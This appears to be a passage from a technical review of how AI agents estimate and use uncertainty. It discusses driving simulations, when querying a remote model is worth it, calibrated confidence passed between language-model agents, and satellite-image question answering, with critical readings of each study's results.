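The beliefs are also miscalibrated because the agents assume that food and predators are equally common, when food is 7.5 times as common at the start of a run. Evidence that gives a 0.65 probability of food under even odds would give 0.93 under the true odds. This error makes the agents more cautious, which partly compensates for the low thresholds.

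Abstaining helps only if the agent's belief reflects its uncertainty. In a second set of runs, Szczecina made predators 1.5 times as likely to receive the wrong label. At the highest noise level, predators were labeled "food" 75% of the time, and the skeptical agents survived for about as short a time as the blind ones.

In these runs, starvation caused a growing share of deaths among the verifying agents as noise increased, partly because they spent more time and energy looking. Starvation also makes up a larger share of deaths when predators kill fewer agents, which explains part of the rise. Even so, the verifying agents lived longer and ate more on average.

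Agents that take a second look do better partly because they have more information, not only because they use the belief better. The second look produces a new label with fewer errors and a more precise measurement. A parked car that takes ten identical images gains no comparable information. Comparing the blind and skeptical policies is the fairest test of how agents use a belief. A robot that explores when no path is safe for every label in its prediction sets is closer to the verify policy.

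### A driving agent with an exact fault signal

Szczecina wrote the three policies by hand, but a learned agent has to discover what to do with uncertainty. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agents had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible behind two vehicles that kept braking. They could only accelerate or brake, and they saw the road in a small overhead image.

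The researchers created faults by deleting the nearest vehicle ahead, both vehicles ahead, the one behind, or all of them from this picture. One agent trained with correct pictures, another with faults that came and went at random, and a third with the same faults plus a signal that identified the current fault exactly. The table gives results from a mixed test in which the fault changed every 50 to 400 time steps.

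| Training | Trials finished | Distance driven | Time spent braking | Gap to the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pictures | 0% | 53 m | 22% | 23 m |
| Faults, no signal | 58% | 133 m | 70% | 38 m |
| Faults and signal | 33% | 116 m | 57% | 29 m |

The informed agent responded to the signal. In one recorded trial, it closed the gap when the signal showed that the picture was correct and dropped back when vehicles ahead were missing from the picture. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that it adapts to the situation and generally completes the task faster. However, its trials were shorter partly because a collision ends a trial. They averaged 2,516 steps against a limit of 7,500, so most of its failures were probably collisions. Even when the pictures were correct throughout, it finished 60% of trials, compared with 70% for the agent without the signal.

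The signal may have added less information than it seems to. The uninformed agent braked 62% of the time with correct pictures and 95% of the time when all the other vehicles were missing from them. There were always two vehicles ahead at the start, so the agent could learn that an empty road probably meant a fault.

Both agents also acted only on the current observation. The signal showed that a vehicle was missing from the picture but not where it was, so the agent could do little except slow down. If it had maintained a belief across observations, it could have combined the signal with the vehicle's last known position.

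In the mixed test, the informed agent earned 16% less reward than the uninformed one. It could have matched the uninformed agent by ignoring the signal, so training did not produce the best use of it. The study describes only one trained agent per condition, and reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can change its behaviour in response to uncertainty without driving better, but not that such signals are harmful in general. Similarly, the forecaster DenseTNT made larger errors when it was given map uncertainty.

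### When more information would change the plan

An agent that can look again or ask for help needs to know when the answer is worth the effort. The best time to ask is often not when the agent is most uncertain.

Suppose the losses on the dark road are the same as before and a pedestrian is present with probability $p$. Without further information, the car's best action has an expected loss of $\min(1, 100p)$. If the car could first learn whether a pedestrian was there, it would brake only when one was, and its expected loss would be $p$. The difference between these two expected losses is the *value of information*. The table compares it with *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty.

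| Probability of a pedestrian | Entropy | Value of a certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 bits | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.10 |

The answer is most useful when the car estimates a probability of 0.01 that the road is occupied, because that estimate, though low, is on the boundary between two actions. At 0.9 the answer is of little use, because the car will brake anyway and braking would usually be right.

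*Not All Uncertainty Matters* applies this idea to a car that can query a large vision-language model on a remote server. The remote model recognizes more kinds of object than the car's own detector but takes longer to respond. The method, called SIGMA, first flags objects to which the detector gives low confidence. It then samples possible positions for the obstacles, runs the car's planner on each sampled scene, and computes the *expected planning gain*:

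$$\text{EPG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_{\text{cautious}} - J_{\text{resolved}}}{J_{\text{cautious}}}\right]$$

Here $J_{\text{cautious}}$ is the cost of the best plan when the car leaves a wide margin around every uncertain obstacle, and $J_{\text{resolved}}$ is the cost when the car knows where the obstacles are. Suppose the cautious plan costs 10, and knowing the obstacles' positions would reduce the cost to 6 in half of the sampled scenes and leave it unchanged in the rest. The expected gain is then 20%. The car sends a query if the gain outweighs the costs of the query and the delay, and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

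The tests in CARLA compared SIGMA with a car that never queried the server and one that queried it at fixed intervals. The table gives the average finishing times in seconds.

| Test | No queries | Fixed intervals | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unknown objects in a fixed layout | 25.9 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| No unknown objects, lower speed | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| One unknown object, lower speed | 48.1 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
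| Two unknown objects, lower speed | 55.4 | 47.6 | 45.4 |
| Junction with a moving unknown vehicle | Failed | 23.4 | 17.3 |

In the first test, SIGMA sent two queries and the fixed schedule sent four. At the junction, the car on the fixed schedule stayed behind a slow vehicle to the end, while SIGMA sent another query and overtook the slow vehicle. With one unknown object or none, the fixed schedule was slightly faster. In the lower-speed tests, SIGMA succeeded in nearly every run. Its largest lead in success rate was just over 6%, or about two runs in 30.

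Some of SIGMA's advantage over the fixed schedule may come from lucky timing. Changing the interval in the first test from 5 to 5.5 seconds cut the fixed schedule's finish time to 23.5 seconds, which removed about a third of the gap. The experiments show that well-timed queries help, but not that planning gain is a better trigger than uncertainty itself, because they don't include a car that queries the server whenever its detector is unsure.

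The formula also measures only part of the value of information. The gain is positive when the answer would show that the road is safer than the plan assumed. If the answer would instead reveal an underestimated danger, the resolved plan would score worse and the gain would be negative, even though the answer might prevent a crash. The method relies on the wide margins to cover such dangers, and it cannot send a query about an object that the detector missed.

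### Passing confidence between language models

Language-model agents often have no reliable confidence estimates to pass on. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task.

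Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents to report confidence and to use it. In their main set-up, one agent searches for part of the answer to a question and passes on a report with a probability that its answer is correct. A second agent reads the report, searches further if necessary and gives the final answer. In another version, the second agent receives two reports. In a third, it checks a complete answer to a logic or mathematics problem.

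The training rewards correct answers and penalizes confidence that doesn't match whether the answer is correct. To teach the second agent to use the confidence score it receives, the training compares the probability of each word in that agent's output with and without the score, and gives more weight to the words whose probability changes most.

After training, they left the reports unchanged but hid the first agent's confidence or replaced it with a random value. The table gives the second agent's accuracy and that of a separate system trained without passing confidence.

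| Confidence passed on | Search, one report | Search, two reports | Checking logic | Checking mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Hidden | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| Random | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| None, separate system | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |

The second agent clearly used the confidence value when deciding whether to search, searching more often when it was low. This matters because each question allows only three searches. In the checking tasks, the agent revised more answers when confidence was low, but it did almost as well when the value was hidden, probably because it could check the reasoning itself. In mathematics, most of the improvement over the separate system therefore came from the training rather than from passing the confidence value between agents.

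The 9-point drop in the first column probably overstates the value of passing confidence, because the agent was trained with a confidence number and then tested without one. The separate system is a fairer comparison in that respect, but it also lacked the calibration training. When Fan and colleagues removed only the extra weighting, accuracy with one report was 55.5%, so learning to use the number accounted for about 3.5 points.

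In mathematics, random confidence reduced accuracy by 5.6 points, while hiding the confidence reduced it by 1.3. This is good evidence that a misleading number can be worse than none. Fan and colleagues also point to a version trained without the calibration loss, which scored 51.8% with two reports, below the system that passed no confidence. That result is better evidence about how the second agent learned than about the effect of an uncalibrated input, because they describe removing the loss only from the second agent's training, which would leave the confidence it received unchanged.

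Knowing which answers are doubtful helps only if the agent can improve them. When the system rechecked the 20% of final answers with the lowest confidence, overall accuracy with one report rose by 0.74 percentage points, a net gain of about one correct answer for every 27 rechecked. Rechecking a random 20% lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, because further searching sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

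### A planner that becomes more confident

*UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) gave detection confidences to a planner based on a vision-language model. Nearby cars send one another text messages about the objects they have detected, with a calibrated confidence for each. If two cars detect the same object, the receiving car keeps the higher confidence. The planner then chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for another vehicle to pass. The next table gives a driving score, which combines progress, obedience to traffic rules and comfort, and the probability the planner assigned to its own plan.

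| Messages from other cars | Driving score | Planner's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 0.43 |
| All messages, not combined | 52.4% | Not reported |
| All messages, combined using confidence | 78.8% | 0.44 |
| Messages from relevant cars only, combined | 80.3% | 0.78 |

Combining the messages made the largest difference, but this step changes both which objects reach the planner and the confidence attached to them. A direct test of the confidence values would give the planner the same list of objects with and without those values.

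The planner's confidence was a poor guide to how well the car drove. Between the first and third rows, confidence rose by only 0.01 while the driving score rose by 30 points. Confidence then nearly doubled when the score rose by another 1.5 points. Bhatt and colleagues report the higher confidence as a 61% reduction in decision uncertainty and treat it as a safety benefit. But their method excludes another car's information if it doesn't make the planner more confident, so the method itself produces some of the increase. This rule could exclude a message about a pedestrian behind a parked van, because the message should make the planner less sure that it can drive on.

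Keeping the higher confidence also discards disagreement. Suppose one car gives a shape a 0.8 probability of being a vehicle and another gives it 0.2. If the prior probability is 0.5 and the cars' errors are independent, the combined probability is 0.5, but the rule keeps 0.8.

### Uncertainty about what is there and what to do

A planner can be highly confident because it has misread the scene. For agents that operate a computer from screenshots, Lin and colleagues separate *grounding uncertainty* (doubt about whether the agent has identified the right thing) from *decision uncertainty* (doubt about whether an action is right if the identification is correct).

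Suppose such an agent is about to archive an email, and the screen shows two similar icons. The agent is 80% sure which icon means "archive" and 99% sure that the user wants to archive the email. If the wrong icon never does what the user wants, the click is right with probability $0.8 \times 0.99$, or about 0.79. An agent that considers only its decision uncertainty will click with 99% confidence.

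Combining doubt about the icon and doubt about the user's wishes into a single figure of 0.79 would make the agent more cautious, but the agent couldn't tell from that figure whether to zoom in or ask the user. Lin and colleagues note that a benchmark that records only whether the whole task succeeded cannot distinguish these two kinds of doubt. Once a misread screen is part of an agent's history, even a well-calibrated estimate of confidence in its later reasoning can be high when that reasoning is wrong.

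*EarthJev* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate score for each stage of a system that answers questions about very large satellite images. A question may come with a box that marks where to look, and the first score is the probability that the box marks the right place. If this probability is high enough, the system answers from that part of the image. Otherwise, it searches more widely. The second score is the probability that a part of the image contains relevant evidence, which determines where the system zooms in. The third is the probability that an answer is correct, and the system uses it to choose between two candidate answers.

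The evidence score was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, because a model can look at the correct building and still get its position or colour wrong, so these scores are not interchangeable.

The test of the boxes comes close to comparing a label with a probability. When the system accepted every box as correct, right boxes raised accuracy by 4.75 points compared with no box, and wrong boxes lowered it by 8.47. When the system checked boxes using the first score, right boxes gave the same gain, but wrong ones lowered accuracy by only 3.41 points. These figures imply that accepting every box improves overall accuracy only if at least about 64% of the boxes are right, and that checking them lowers this threshold to about 42%.

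Across five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.2% with the evidence score, to 52.6% with the check on boxes, and to 53.1% with the calibrated choice between answers. Most of the gain came from the check on boxes, which tests whether the system was looking in the right place.

Calibration reduced the expected calibration error of the answer scores from 0.194 to 0.029, but choosing between two candidate answers by calibrated instead of raw confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The answers come from two layouts of the same image fragments, and Dai and colleagues calibrate each layout's scores separately. Their correction keeps the order of scores within a layout, so it can change the choice only when the two answers differ and the two layouts need different corrections. Calibration would probably matter more if the system had to decide whether to answer or pass the question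 to a person, because it would then compare the confidence with a fixed threshold.
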